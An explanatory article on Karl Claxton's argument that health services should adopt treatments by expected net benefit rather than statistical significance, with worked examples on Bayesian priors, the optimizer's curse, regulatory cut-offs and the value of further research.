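# Claxton's "The Irrelevance of Inference": choosing by expected net benefit instead of statistical significance

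## What Claxton argued, and against what

In *The irrelevance of inference*, published in the *Journal of Health Economics*, Karl Claxton (1999) argued that when the evidence is uncertain, a health system should use whichever treatment has the highest expected net benefit, whether or not the difference between the treatments is statistically significant. Net benefit is roughly the value of the health a treatment produces minus its cost. Uncertainty about the difference matters for a separate decision, whether to pay for more research. "Inference" here means drawing conclusions about a population from a sample, and Claxton was arguing against tests that sort results into significant and non-significant.

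The typical case is a health service that already pays for one treatment and must decide about a newer one. The newer treatment costs more and did somewhat better in a trial comparing the two, but the trial was too small to settle how much better it is. The service has a fixed budget, so it cannot spend the same money on both the new treatment and other patients. The adoption decision is which treatment to use now, given the existing evidence, and the research decision is whether to pay for more evidence.

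### The terms and a worked example

Economists usually measure health gains in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is one year of life in full health, or two years at half of full health. To compare health with money, a decision-maker needs a threshold, which is the amount of money it considers one extra QALY to be worth. Griffin (2010) explains the reasoning behind this threshold in *Dealing with uncertainty in the economic evaluation of health care technologies*. Under a fixed budget, a more expensive treatment displaces other care, so the health service has to weigh the health gained against the health lost. The displaced care is hard to identify in practice, so the service can instead use an estimate of how much health the budget buys at the margin.

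Net benefit is the health gain multiplied by the threshold, minus cost. Incremental net benefit is the net benefit of one option minus that of the alternative.

Suppose a trial finds that a new treatment adds 0.04 QALYs per patient, about two weeks in full health, with a standard error of 0.02. (The standard error measures how far an estimate typically strays from the truth through the luck of the sample.) The new treatment costs £500 more than the old one, and that figure is certain. At an illustrative threshold of £25,000 per QALY:

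- incremental net benefit = £25,000 × 0.04 − £500 = £500 per patient
- its standard error = £25,000 × 0.02 = £500

A result is statistically significant if it would be rare when the true difference is zero, with "rare" defined by a chosen cut-off such as 5%. The usual test divides the estimate by its standard error to get a number, z, and at the 5% cut-off the result is significant if z is above 1.96 or below -1.96. The health gain has a z of 2, so it is significant. The net benefit has a z of 1, which is well short of significance. Both tests use the same data, but they try to reject different assumptions, called null hypotheses. The first is that the new treatment has no effect on health, and the second is that it is worth exactly what it costs.

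A Bayesian analyst would instead describe the evidence with probabilities. The prior is the set of probabilities given to possible effect sizes before seeing the data, and the posterior is the set after seeing it. With a flat prior, under which all effect sizes are equally likely, the posterior for incremental net benefit is a bell curve centred on £500 with a standard deviation of £500. About 16% of that curve lies below zero, so the chance of being wrong is about 16% if the new treatment is adopted and 84% if it is refused.

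### What health economists were testing

For most of the 1990s, the statistical side of the field approached a question like this with tests and confidence intervals. Dakin and Wordsworth, in *Cost-minimisation analysis versus cost-effectiveness analysis, revisited*, describe one habit, which was to run separate hypothesis tests on effects and on costs, in sequence. If the difference in effects was not significant, textbooks advised analysts to treat the two options as equally effective and recommend the cheaper one, a method called cost-minimisation analysis. Andrew Briggs and Bernie O'Brien pronounced it dead in 2001, and by Dakin and Wordsworth's count it fell from 8% of published economic evaluations in 1999 to 1% in 2009.

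The other habit was to put a confidence interval around the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio, the extra cost divided by the extra health. In the example the ratio is £500 ÷ 0.04, or £12,500 per QALY, comfortably under the threshold. But the ratio grows without limit as the health gain approaches zero, and a negative ratio can mean either a cheaper, better treatment or a more expensive, worse one. The 95% interval for the health gain here runs from 0.0008 to 0.0792 QALYs, so the interval for the ratio runs from about £6,300 to £625,000 per QALY, which is hard for a committee to use.

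Using net benefit removes the division, but an analyst can still test whether it is significantly above zero, and many did. Bader, Cossin and colleagues (2018), in *A new approach for sample size calculation in cost-effectiveness studies*, report that most methods for choosing the size of a cost-effectiveness trial are still based on this kind of test.

Claxton's alternative came from outside medicine. In 1961 Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer, at Harvard Business School, set out a theory of statistics for people who have to make decisions. The decision-maker lists the available actions, assigns probabilities to the things that might be true, and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. New information is worth whatever it adds to that expected payoff by changing the action. *A Pilot Study of Value of Information Analysis to Support Research Recommendations* (Claxton, Eggington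 and colleagues, 2005) recounts that engineers and environmental risk analysts used these methods before health economists did.

Statisticians were also split over whether their methods were for making decisions or drawing conclusions. The encyclopedia entry *Statistics, Foundations of* describes standard practice as an uneasy combination of the view of Jerzy Neyman, Egon Pearson and Abraham Wald that statistics is a science of decision-making, and the significance tests of Ronald Fisher, who regarded them as tools of inference. Health economists had adopted these tests along with other standard statistical methods. Claxton disputed that the tests suited purchasing decisions.

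### The argument

Patients keep arriving while the evidence is incomplete, and each of them gets one treatment or the other. Andrea Gabrio's blog post explaining the 1999 paper to statisticians, *Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?* (2020), centres on the health service's need to pick one of several mutually exclusive options without deferring the choice. A scientist can leave a hypothesis open for ten years, but a health service that calls a new treatment "not proven" has chosen the old one for everyone who falls ill in the meantime.

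Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis*, illustrate the point with a statistician who can take either of two buses to catch a train. Based on past journey times, one bus arrives in time on 70% of trips and the other on 67%. The difference is far from significant (p = 0.6, meaning that a gap at least this large would turn up 60% of the time if the buses were equally good). The statistician should still take the first bus, because ignoring the difference on the grounds that it is not significant would mean choosing at random.

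Gabrio allows at the end of the post that a decision-maker could always keep the money and wait for better evidence. But keeping the money has its own costs and health effects, so it should be compared with the other options in the same way.

In a health service, people who decline to decide rarely toss a coin. They carry on with whatever they were doing. Significance testing builds this preference in, because the null hypothesis gives the incumbent the benefit of the doubt. But which treatment came first is an accident of history, and it has no bearing on how much good either will do for the next patient. The example shows how much can hang on it:

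| Null hypothesis | z | Verdict at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| The new treatment does nothing for health | 2 | Adopt the new treatment |
| The new treatment is worth exactly what it costs | 1 | Keep the old treatment |
| The new treatment is already standard, and going back to the old one gains nothing | −1 | Keep the new treatment |

In the last two rows the evidence and the measure of value are identical, and the verdicts are opposite.

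Measured in net benefit, wrongly adopting a treatment is no worse than wrongly refusing one, which removes one possible defence of the tilt towards the incumbent. Whether the new treatment is really £300 per patient better or £300 worse than the old one, choosing wrongly loses £300 per patient. Patients bear the loss in both cases, either directly or through care that the budget no longer covers.

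Bader and colleagues add that when a difference is significant, the p-value gives the risk that there is truly no difference, and that if there is none, choosing either treatment has no consequence. The wording is loose, because a p-value does not give the probability that a hypothesis is true. This is one of the American Statistical Association's principles, which are reproduced in slides from the Australian Clinical Trials Alliance, ACTA (2026). Their point still holds, because the 5% threshold limits how often a test raises a false alarm when the two options are equally good, and if they are equally good in net benefit, acting on a false alarm loses no net benefit.

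That leaves the cut-off without a justification. A two-sided 5% test of net benefit supports adopting the new treatment only when the probability that it is worse, on a flat prior, is below 2.5%. If each kind of mistake always caused the same loss, this rule would make sense only for someone who thought a wrong adoption 39 times as bad as a wrong refusal. Nobody running a health budget has defended that ratio, and a 10% or 1% cut-off would imply a different one. The test is so strict that the example's net benefit would become significant only at a threshold of £625,000 per QALY, fifty times the £12,500 at which the treatment starts to be worth its cost on average.

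Claxton therefore concludes that rules of inference are "arbitrary and entirely irrelevant" to these choices, in Bader and colleagues' restatement, and that the choices should be based on mean net benefit. Griffin argues that any allocation other than the one with the highest expected net benefit has a lower expected level of health. The American Statistical Association's list includes a milder principle, that policy decisions should not rest *only* on whether a p-value passes a threshold, whereas Claxton gives the p-value no role at all in the adoption decision.

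Choosing by expected net benefit also differs from choosing the treatment most likely to be cost-effective. Claxton and colleagues give an illustration in which a treatment costs £51,682 per QALY gained and has a 0.472 probability of being cost-effective at a threshold of that amount. If the threshold were just above £51,682, they would adopt the treatment even though it is more likely than not to be cost-ineffective. The distribution of net benefit has a long upper tail, so the less likely gains are large enough to outweigh the more likely losses.

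### Ranges of equivalence

The objection can also apply to Bayesian analyses. Some Bayesian analysts define a range of equivalence, a band around zero where they consider differences too small to matter, and declare one treatment better only if most of the posterior lies beyond it. Suppose the band in the example runs from −£200 to £200 and the analyst requires 95% of the probability to be above it. About 73% of the posterior is above the band, 19% inside it and 8% below, so the analyst finds "no clear difference" and the old treatment stays in use.

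This has the same defects as the significance test, and it also requires the analyst to pick both a width and a required probability, neither of which the decision problem supplies. The existing treatment is still kept by default, and the band discards differences that are worth having. In clinical research it can be sensible to ignore a small improvement, because side effects or expense might cancel it out. Net benefit already accounts for both, provided the analyst has calculated it correctly. Vickers and colleagues conclude that once a single scale includes every relevant consideration, the option with the higher score should be chosen, however small the difference. If switching treatments itself costs money, that cost should be included in the calculation.

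### What it costs to refuse

If 10,000 patients are due for treatment, rejecting the new treatment because its net benefit is not statistically significant means giving up an expected £5 million (10,000 × £500). In health terms, the new treatment would add 400 QALYs but use £5 million that could have bought 200 QALYs elsewhere, so rejecting it loses an expected 200 QALYs. A trial nearly four times as large with the same averages would have made the net benefit significant, but the expected gain per patient would still have been £500.

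The £5 million is an expectation, and there is still a 16% chance that refusal would have turned out better. Claxton and colleagues want the service to decide at the same time whether to commission further research, rather than adopt treatments on thin evidence and forget about them. The research decision depends heavily on the spread of the posterior, which determines the expected value of perfect information, the most that further research could be worth.

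Dakin and Wordsworth show the two approaches reaching opposite conclusions in a real trial. The Scottish Unexplained Infertility Trial compared intrauterine insemination with waiting. Insemination cost significantly more and produced six extra live births per 100 women, with a p-value of 0.09. The sequential procedure excludes the extra births as non-significant and favours waiting because it is cheaper. If the births are instead counted at their average, insemination costs £5,604 per extra live birth. Surveys have found that people value a live birth at £10,000 to £1 million, so this approach favours insemination.

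The same problem arises with medical prediction models, where showing statistical significance can require impractically large samples. Vickers and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that helps doctors decide which men need a prostate biopsy. They score it on a related scale that weighs cancers found against unnecessary biopsies. When it is tested on 600 men, with doctors performing a biopsy at a cancer risk of 10% or more, the model does as much good as sparing 9 in every 100 men a biopsy without missing any cancers. Its advantage over performing a biopsy on everyone has a p-value of 0.058. A study would need four or five times as many men to have reasonable power to show significance. If doctors acted at a risk of 5% instead, even a study of 250,000 men would probably not show a significant advantage.

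## Choosing an option on the evidence at hand

An adoption decision by expected net benefit takes four steps:

1. List every option, including the current treatment and, where possible, no treatment.
2. Put the costs and health effects of each option on one scale, here net benefit in pounds per patient.
3. Combine the data with a prior to get a posterior for each option's net benefit.
4. Choose the option with the highest posterior mean.

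Leaving an option off the list can hide the best choice. Vickers and colleagues describe a comparison of two models, Sunnybrook and PCPT, that predict which men have prostate cancer. Sunnybrook was better at separating higher-risk men from lower-risk ones, so comparing only the two models would probably have favoured it. But doctors could also biopsy every man with a suspicious blood test. Neither model did more good than that unless doctors reserved biopsies for men whose risk of cancer was above 30%, and few men would want a threshold that high.

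The third step causes more trouble because analysts are tempted to leave out the prior and treat the trial's estimate as the posterior mean.

### A trial estimate is not a posterior mean

The £500 expected gain in the running example depends on a flat prior, under which a gain of forty healthy years per patient is as likely as a gain of two weeks. Nobody believes that about a new treatment. If large gains are rare, a large estimate is probably partly due to luck, and the posterior mean should be smaller than the estimate.

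Gelman, in *(Trying to) clear up a misunderstanding about decision analysis and significance testing* (2024), works out how much smaller. Let C be the cost of an innovation and s the standard error of the estimated benefit. The prior is a bell curve centred on zero benefit, with standard deviation σ0. The posterior mean is an average of the estimate and zero, weighted by their precisions, 1/s² and 1/σ0²:

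- posterior mean = estimate × (1/s²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/σ0²) = estimate ÷ (1 + (s/σ0)²)

Adoption pays if the posterior mean is greater than C, so the rule is:

- adopt if estimate > C × (1 + (s/σ0)²)

In the running example the health gain is worth an estimated £1,000, with s = £500 and C = £500. The answer depends on the spread of the prior:

| Prior spread (σ0) | Estimate needed to adopt | Posterior mean of health gain | Expected net benefit of adopting |
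|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (flat prior) | £500 | £1,000 | £500 |
| £1,000 | £625 | £800 | £300 |
| £500 | £1,000 | £500 | £0 |
| £250 | £2,500 | £200 | −£300 |

With a spread of £1,000, the new treatment is still worth adopting, though the chance that adopting it is a mistake rises from 16% to 25%. With a spread of £500, the chooser is indifferent.

The trial's precision bears on adoption under any prior except a flat one, for which the standard error drops out of the rule. Suppose σ0 is £500 and the trial had been four times as large, with the same averages. The standard error would be £250, the posterior mean would be £800, and adopting would gain an expected £300 instead of nothing.

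This rule is still not a significance test. The psychologist Daniël Lakens had argued that any yes-or-no decision rests on a critical value, which he could convert into a p-value. Gelman replies that the p-value would differ from problem to problem. He gives the example of an innovation that costs $10,000, with a prior spread of $100,000. If the standard error is $10,000, the company should adopt it when the estimate is above $10,100 (a z of about 1). If the standard error is $100,000, the company should adopt it when the estimate is above $20,000 (a z of only 0.2). Gelman can get a fixed cut-off from a Bayesian analysis only by assuming that a gain of a billion dollars is worth no more than a gain of 50 cents.

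The prior should come from the record of similar treatments. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers it natural to be sceptical of a new drug when several closely related ones have failed (*Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, 2026). If people disagree about the prior, the analyst can report the value at which the decision changes. Vickers and colleagues cite an analysis of steroids for pregnant women who had a respiratory infection and were at risk of giving birth early. Its central estimate put the risk of intensive care on steroids at 22%, and steroids would have been the worse choice only if that risk had reached 32%. In the running example, the decision changes at a prior spread of £500, or 0.02 QALYs. A committee can then ask whether treatments of this kind typically differ by more than a week of full health.

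### Picking the best of several estimates

Suppose a health service compares three treatments that are in fact equally good, and estimates the net benefit of each with a standard error of £500. It will pick whichever did best in its trial, which was probably luck. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but selecting the highest introduces a bias. On average, the winning estimate will be too high by 0.85 standard errors, or about £425 per patient. With 30 treatments, the excess is about two standard errors, or £1,000, according to figures quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

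The curse weakens when the options' true values differ, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler reported before they corrected a simulation error in 2007. If the true values of three options are one standard error apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard errors, not the 0.22 first reported, and the option with the highest estimate is the best one 73% of the time. If they are two standard errors apart, the expected disappointment falls to 0.21 standard errors and that option is the best one 92% of the time.

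Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, points out that the curse lies in the over-optimistic forecast and that the decision itself may be fine. That is true of a choice among options with the same prior and equally precise estimates, because the prior shrinks every estimate by the same proportion and leaves their order alone. When precision varies, the order can change. Take two new treatments that each cost £500 more than the old one, with a prior spread of £1,000:

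- Treatment A has an estimated health gain of £1,000 and a standard error of £500. Its posterior mean is £800, for an expected net benefit of £300.
- Treatment B has an estimated health gain of £1,400 and a standard error of £1,500. Its posterior mean is £431, for an expected net benefit of −£69.

On the raw estimates B beats A by £400. On the posterior means B is worse than the old treatment.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is the third step of the procedure, ranking the options by posterior mean. *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* objects that this is often unrealistic, because some uncertainty is too poorly understood to express as precise probabilities. The objection is strongest for one-off choices with nothing to compare them to. A health service usually has earlier trials of similar treatments. If it leaves out the prior, it is in effect using a flat one, which is harder to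 defend than a rough guess.

### Significance as a safeguard

Requiring a significant result would also screen out many lucky estimates, along with a great deal else. Vickers and colleagues say a bus passenger should take the faster route even if its lead is half a percentage point. They calculated what requiring significance would mean for their hypothetical prostate model.

A model's score is the proportion of men in whom it finds cancer, minus a penalty for unnecessary biopsies. If doctors perform a biopsy when the risk of cancer is 10% or more, the odds at that threshold are 1 to 9, so nine unnecessary biopsies count as much as one cancer found. The model scores 0.1674, and performing a biopsy on everyone scores 0.1574. The difference of 0.01, multiplied by nine, is 0.09, or 9 biopsies avoided per 100 men.

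The p-value for this advantage varies widely with the risk at which doctors act. In the same 600 men, it is 0.0052 at a risk of 15%, 0.058 at 10% and 0.8 at 7.5%. A study with reasonable power at 7.5% would need about 12,000 men. Comparing two models requires even more men because the differences are smaller. If the difference is half as large, the study needs 10,000 to 12,000 men at a risk of 10%, 50,000 at 7.5% and "many millions" at 5%.

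Vickers and colleagues would use the model with the highest net benefit even if the confidence interval included substantial harm, though in that case they would also call for more data. They still support significance testing at an earlier stage. They argue that a decision analysis should include only drugs that trials have shown to work, and that statisticians should worry about a model whose predictors are mostly non-significant, because models built on pure noise can look useful.

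The worry about noise is sound. It is close to the optimizer's curse, because fitting a model means searching many possible formulas for the one that looks best. But requiring drugs to pass a significance test before they enter the analysis brings back part of what Claxton objected to, since a drug with a promising but non-significant effect could never be chosen. A sceptical prior deals with noise without excluding such a drug.

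### Whether to be cautious about risk

A certain gain of £300 per patient has the same posterior mean as an even chance of gaining £1,600 or losing £1,000. Many people would prefer the certain gain. For money, the usual explanation is that each extra pound matters less the more someone already has, so a loss hurts more than an equal gain helps.

Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued in 1970 that governments should ignore this kind of risk. Their reason, as quoted in Gardner's (1979) *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy*, is that the government spreads the risk of each investment over many people. The cost of bearing a small risk grows with the square of its size. If a million people share a risk equally, each bears a million-millionth of the cost one person would bear alone, and their combined cost is a millionth of it. In the running example, the standard error of £500 per patient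 comes to £5 million for 10,000 patients, or ten pence for each of 50 million taxpayers.

The theorem depends on conditions that may not hold. *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem* (1977) gives the example of an irrigation project, which raises farmers' incomes and therefore their taxes, so the project affects public finances beyond its own costs. Health care poses a more basic difficulty, because a patient who gets the worse treatment bears the loss of health alone, whereas taxpayers can share a financial loss.

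In *Uncertainty and Risk in HTA Decision Making*, Barnsley, Cubi-Molla and colleagues (2016) argue instead from pooling, since Britain's National Health Service makes many adoption decisions and good and bad luck across them should roughly cancel out. They also found that people are only very slightly averse to risks to their health, too little to affect policy. They recommend that committees at NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the health service, be neutral about risk, whereas NICE's manual told them to be "more cautious" when cost-effectiveness was less certain. A pharmaceutical industry group commissioned the work, and drug companies stand to gain if committees worry less about uncertainty, but the argument can be judged on its merits.

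Pooling works when the errors are independent. If analysts regularly use models that favour new drugs, or if the threshold is too high, many decisions will be wrong in the same direction, and making more of them will not cancel the errors. Barnsley and colleagues therefore separate sampling error from bias, and want committees to look for the most plausible estimate after considering possible biases. A committee that distrusts a company's model should lower its estimate of the net benefit. If it then also demands an extra margin for the same doubt, it counts the doubt twice. Costs that the service cannot recover if it reverses a decision are a separate reason for caution, and they affect whether to wait for more research.

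### Choosing without a prior

The economist Charles Manski proposed a rule for people who are unwilling to state a prior. Tetenov (2017), in *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, compares it with the more obvious alternative of judging each option by its worst possible outcome. Someone who does that will never adopt a new treatment, however good the data, because any new treatment might be harmful.

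Manski judges decision rules by regret, the net benefit lost by not making the best choice. For each possible truth, the analyst calculates a rule's expected regret by multiplying that loss by the chance that the rule chooses wrongly. The analyst then picks the rule whose largest expected regret is smallest. If the sampling error is bell-shaped, this minimax-regret rule is to adopt an option when its estimated net benefit is above zero, which amounts to a significance test with a cut-off of 50%.

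In the running example, the rule's expected regret is highest, at £85 per patient, when the true net benefit is about ±£375. The rule then chooses wrongly 23% of the time. With a one-sided 5% test of net benefit, the highest expected regret is about £4.10 from wrong adoptions and £419 from wrong refusals. Tetenov calculated that, to justify that test, a decision-maker would have to weigh losses from wrong adoption 102 times as heavily as losses from wrong refusal.

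Minimax regret leads to the same choice as a flat prior and has the same weakness. With either, a positive estimate from one tiny trial is enough to justify adopting an implausible remedy. Minimax regret is a reasonable fallback when there is no relevant record or a committee cannot agree on one, but it is a poor rule when many weak products are competing for approval. The best defence of significance testing starts from that situation.

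### Cut-offs as deterrents

One defence of significance tests applies only where people can decline to choose. Rice and Krakauer (2023), in *Three-Decision Methods*, treat a test as a choice between claiming that an effect is positive, claiming that it is negative, and making no claim. If the loss from making no claim is a fortieth of the loss from getting the direction wrong, the best rule closely resembles the ordinary 5% test. This rule suits a scientific report but not a health service, which has no equivalent of making no claim.

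Aleksey Tetenov's defence applies even when a decision is forced. In *An economic theory of statistical testing* (2016), he considers a company that knows more about its product than the regulator does. The regulator announces an approval rule, and the company then pays for a trial only if the chance of approval multiplied by the profit from approval exceeds the cost of the trial.

The regulator can set the approval cut-off to deter companies from submitting bad products. Suppose a trial costs £10 million and approval is worth £100 million. If a product with no net value has a 10% chance of passing, its maker would expect to break even, and the maker of a harmful product would expect to lose money. The right cut-off for that chance is therefore the cost of the trial divided by the profit from approval. A looser cut-off would attract harmful products, and a stricter one would reject more good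 products without deterring any more bad ones. Repeating trials in the hope of a lucky result would not be profitable either, as long as the company pays the full cost of each.

Tetenov uses average figures for the large, late-stage trials that precede approval, dividing a trial cost of $119.2 million by a profit of $802 million to get a cut-off of 14.9%. The profit figure is the average research spending per approved drug, which an earlier study had found to be about equal to profits. Drugs in the top tenth by sales earn about 5.5 times as much, which lowers the cut-off to 2.7%. The treatment in the running example would narrowly fail at the 14.9% cut-off, because a net benefit with a z of 1 has a one-sided p-value of 15.9%.

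This is a good argument for a regulator dealing with companies that choose what to submit. It gives much less support to testing when comparing two established treatments, where nobody is deciding whether to submit a product. It also depends on pessimism about the products companies might submit. Tetenov shows that a regulator with a prior would always accept somewhat weaker evidence, letting in a few slightly harmful products in exchange for more of the good ones. Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, also derive the best cut-off from the company's incentives, and check their model against data on drug approvals.

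None of this supports a single cut-off for every drug. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates cut-offs from the harm that each kind of error does to patients, using US data on the burden of disease. In an earlier version of the paper, the best cut-off for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and was treated in the analysis as having no existing therapy, was 27.9%, compared with the standard 2.5%. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, even 2.5% was too lenient.

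The FDA still almost always uses the one-sided 2.5% cut-off for conventional trials. Its draft guidance of January 2026 allows other criteria for Bayesian trials, usually a required probability that the drug's effect exceeds some minimum. A company can set that probability so that false positives stay at 2.5%, which in a simple trial with a flat prior reproduces the ordinary test. It can also argue that, for example, a 2% chance of the drug being ineffective is acceptable for the disease being treated. The guidance also allows criteria that minimise expected loss, counting the harm from approving an ineffective drug and from rejecting an effective one. This is close to Claxton's approach, but it covers only safety and effectiveness, so a health service would still have to work out whether the drug was worth its price. The guidance is not binding, and it was still a draft in June, according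 to *FDA's Draft Guidance On Bayesian Methods* (2026) in the trade newsletter Clinical Leader.

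## Deciding whether to pay for more evidence

More evidence helps patients only if it leads someone to choose differently. In the running example, the service will adopt the new treatment on current evidence. If a second trial confirms that the treatment is worth its cost, everyone will be more confident, but patients will get the same treatment as they would have without the trial. The trial helps only if it shows that the treatment is not worth its cost and the service goes back to the old one. Its value depends on how likely that is and how much patients would gain from the switch.

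### The value of perfect information

The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the expected gain from choosing with all uncertainty removed:

- EVPI = E[max NB(θ)] − max E[NB(θ)]

θ stands for all the uncertain quantities, NB(θ) is an option's net benefit for a given value of θ, "max" means taking the best option, and E means averaging over the posterior. The first term is the expected net benefit if the decision-maker learns the true θ before choosing, and the second is the expected net benefit if they have to choose using only each option's average net benefit.

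With two options and a bell-shaped posterior, there is a shortcut:

- EVPI per patient = spread × L(z)
- L(z) = φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z))

The spread is the standard deviation of the posterior for incremental net benefit, and z is the absolute value of the posterior's mean divided by the spread. φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and 1 − Φ(z) is the area under the curve beyond z. The formula adds up every possible loss from a wrong choice, each weighted by its probability.

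In the running example, with the flat prior, the mean and the spread are both £500, so z is 1. L(1) is 0.242 − 0.159 = 0.083, so EVPI is about £42 per patient. This is the 16% chance that adoption is a mistake multiplied by the average loss if it is, about £263 per patient. For 10,000 patients, EVPI is about £417,000, and no study of this question is worth more than that.

EVPI falls quickly as the expected net benefit moves away from zero. With the same spread, it would be £199 per patient at an expected net benefit of zero and about £4 at £1,000. A sceptical prior can therefore make research more valuable. The prior that left the chooser indifferent in the previous section narrows the spread to £354, which alone would lower EVPI, but it also moves the expected net benefit to zero, and EVPI rises to £141.

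### The value of a particular study

A real study leaves some uncertainty. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the expected gain from choosing after seeing its results, before subtracting its cost. Vervaart (2024), in *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data*, gives the formula, in which X stands for the results the study might produce:

- EVSI = E[max E(NB | X)] − max E[NB]

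The same shortcut works, but it now uses the spread of the future posterior mean, which measures how far the study is likely to move the estimate. The variance of that mean is the current variance minus the variance that will remain after the study. A trial as informative as the existing evidence would halve the current variance from 250,000 to 125,000. The future posterior mean therefore also has a variance of 125,000, which gives a spread of £354. That makes z 1.41 and L(z) 0.0355, so EVSI is about £12.60 per patient. This is less than a third of the EVPI, even though the trial halves the variance, because the trial has only an 8% chance of reversing the decision.

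The analyst multiplies EVSI per patient by the number of patients who can still benefit to get the trial's total value. Suppose the 10,000 patients arrive evenly over ten years and the trial's results are available after one. The results can help the remaining 9,000 patients, so the trial is worth about £113,000. The expected net benefit of sampling is this total minus the cost of the trial. The service gains an expected £33,000 if the trial costs £80,000, but loses an expected £37,000 if it costs £150,000.

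The number of patients is often the most uncertain figure in the calculation. Vervaart reports that analysts have assumed the information stays useful for anywhere from 5 to 15 years, depending on how soon they expect new treatments or price changes. If a better drug replaced both treatments after five years, the trial could help only 4,000 patients and would be worth £50,000, less than the £80,000 it would cost. Analysts usually discount later benefits. At 3.5% a year, the 9,000 patients count as about 7,600, and the trial is worth about £96,000.

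Eckermann and Willan (2008), in *Time and expected value of sample information wait for no patient*, found that earlier calculations excluded a trial's own patients from those who would benefit from its results, but still counted patients treated elsewhere while it was running. Correcting this lowers the value of every trial and favours smaller ones if large trials take longer to recruit.

The shortcut does not suit every problem. Cancer trials, for example, often report while most patients are still alive, and analysts have to extrapolate their survival. Vervaart uses simulation instead:

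1. Draw a possible truth from the posterior and calculate each option's net benefit.
2. Simulate the data that the study would produce if that were the truth.
3. Repeat this many times, then use regression to estimate the expected net benefit of each option given each simulated set of data.
4. Average the net benefit of the best option across the simulated data sets, and subtract the net benefit of the option that is best on current evidence.

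For survival data, the regression needs only the number of deaths and the patients' total follow-up time from each simulated data set.

### How large a trial should be

A conventional sample size gives the trial a good chance of a significant result, typically 80% or 90%, if the treatment has some assumed effect. The alternative is to choose the size with the highest expected net benefit of sampling. Suppose a trial in the running example costs £40,000 to set up, plus £40,000 for each multiple of the existing evidence it provides, and that it reports after a year whatever its size:

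| Information, relative to existing evidence | EVSI per patient | Value for 9,000 patients | Cost | Expected net benefit of sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | £4.90 | £44,000 | £60,000 | −£16,000 |
| Equal | £12.60 | £113,000 | £80,000 | £33,000 |
| Three times | £26.60 | £240,000 | £160,000 | £80,000 |
| Eight times | £34.90 | £314,000 | £360,000 | −£46,000 |

The best trial size is between two and three times the existing evidence. The smallest trial wastes money because it would rarely change the decision, while too much of the largest trial's cost goes to removing the last of the uncertainty.

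Bader and colleagues use a related method to plan a French trial of telemedicine for nursing-home residents with chronic wounds. They keep adding pairs of participants until the cost of another pair, about €4,500, exceeds the amount by which it would reduce the remaining EVPI. This gives 328 participants, compared with 306 from a conventional calculation. The two figures could have been further apart, because only the first depends on how many residents have such wounds and what each participant costs. But Bader and colleagues assume that telemedicine is €968 per patient better, which is what the trial is meant to find out.

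A re-analysis of the Australian TEXT ME trial has the same problem. The trial sent text messages about smoking, diet and exercise to people with heart disease. It enrolled 710 people to detect a fall in cholesterol and found one (p = 0.04). Graves, Barnett and colleagues (2018), in *Smaller clinical trials for decision making*, drew random samples of 100 to 700 patients from the data, 500 times at each size. The fall in cholesterol was statistically significant in most samples only at sizes of 500 or more. The economic analysis favoured the messages in every sample, even at 100 patients.

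The statistician Stephen Senn, who refereed the paper, objected that drawing samples from a trial in which the treatment did well means simulating a world in which it works. Someone planning a trial does not know whether it works. Graves and colleagues responded by adding a simulation in which the messages had no effect, and found that adopting them would be a poor decision at any sample size. But this simulation also fixes the answer in advance, by setting the reduction in risk to zero.

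The contrast between the two analyses is also less striking than it looks, because the significance test covered only cholesterol, while the economic analysis also included blood pressure and smoking, where the trial's results were much stronger (p < 0.001). The re-analysis supports Claxton on the adoption decision, since a non-significant cholesterol result would have been a bad reason to reject the messages. It does not show that 100 patients would have been the right number to enrol, because Graves and colleagues did not calculate what a trial of any size was worth before it began.

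### Whether to adopt before the research reports

Adoption and research are separate decisions if the service can adopt the treatment now, run the trial at the same time and drop the treatment at no cost if the results are bad. Withholding the new treatment for a year would then forgo an expected £500 for each of 1,000 patients, or £500,000, while the trial is worth only £113,000. Even perfect information after a year would be worth only £375,000 to the remaining patients.

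Now suppose that adoption also needs £3 million of equipment with no resale value, and that a year's research would remove all uncertainty. Before subtracting the cost of the research, the options compare as follows:

| Option | No equipment needed | £3 million of equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt without research | £5.00 million | £2.00 million |
| Adopt while researching | £5.37 million | £2.37 million |
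| Wait for the research | £4.87 million | £2.64 million |

If the service waits, it will buy the equipment only if the true net benefit is above £333 per patient, because the benefit to the remaining 9,000 patients must cover the £3 million cost. There is a 37% chance that it will not buy. If it buys the equipment first, it cannot recover the £3 million, so it should keep using the treatment as long as the net benefit is above zero. Waiting becomes the better choice once the equipment costs more than about £2.2 million.

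Economists call the value of being able to postpone a decision an option value. Palmer and Smith (1999), in *Incorporating Option Values Into the Economic Evaluation of Health Care Technologies*, argued that health economists were neglecting it. In their example, an investment costs 4,500 and has a 40% chance of producing benefits of 400 a year forever and a 60% chance of producing 200. At a discount rate of 5%, investing immediately is worth 1,100 on average. Waiting a year to learn the size of the benefits, and investing only if they are 400, is worth 1,333 on average.

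In their more general model, a treatment's estimated value changes randomly, with a standard deviation of 10% a year. Adopting the treatment immediately is then best only if its benefits exceed its costs by at least 37%, which lowers a threshold of £20,000 per QALY to £14,600.

That reduction does not apply to every new treatment. Palmer and Smith's model assumes that the service pays the whole cost at the start and can never recover it, whereas a service that buys a drug patient by patient can stop. They agree that treatments differ in this respect, and point out that even a screening programme with low set-up costs can be hard to withdraw once people expect it. Their model also assumes that information arrives by itself while the service waits. They suggested combining it with Claxton's then forthcoming work on deciding what research to do.

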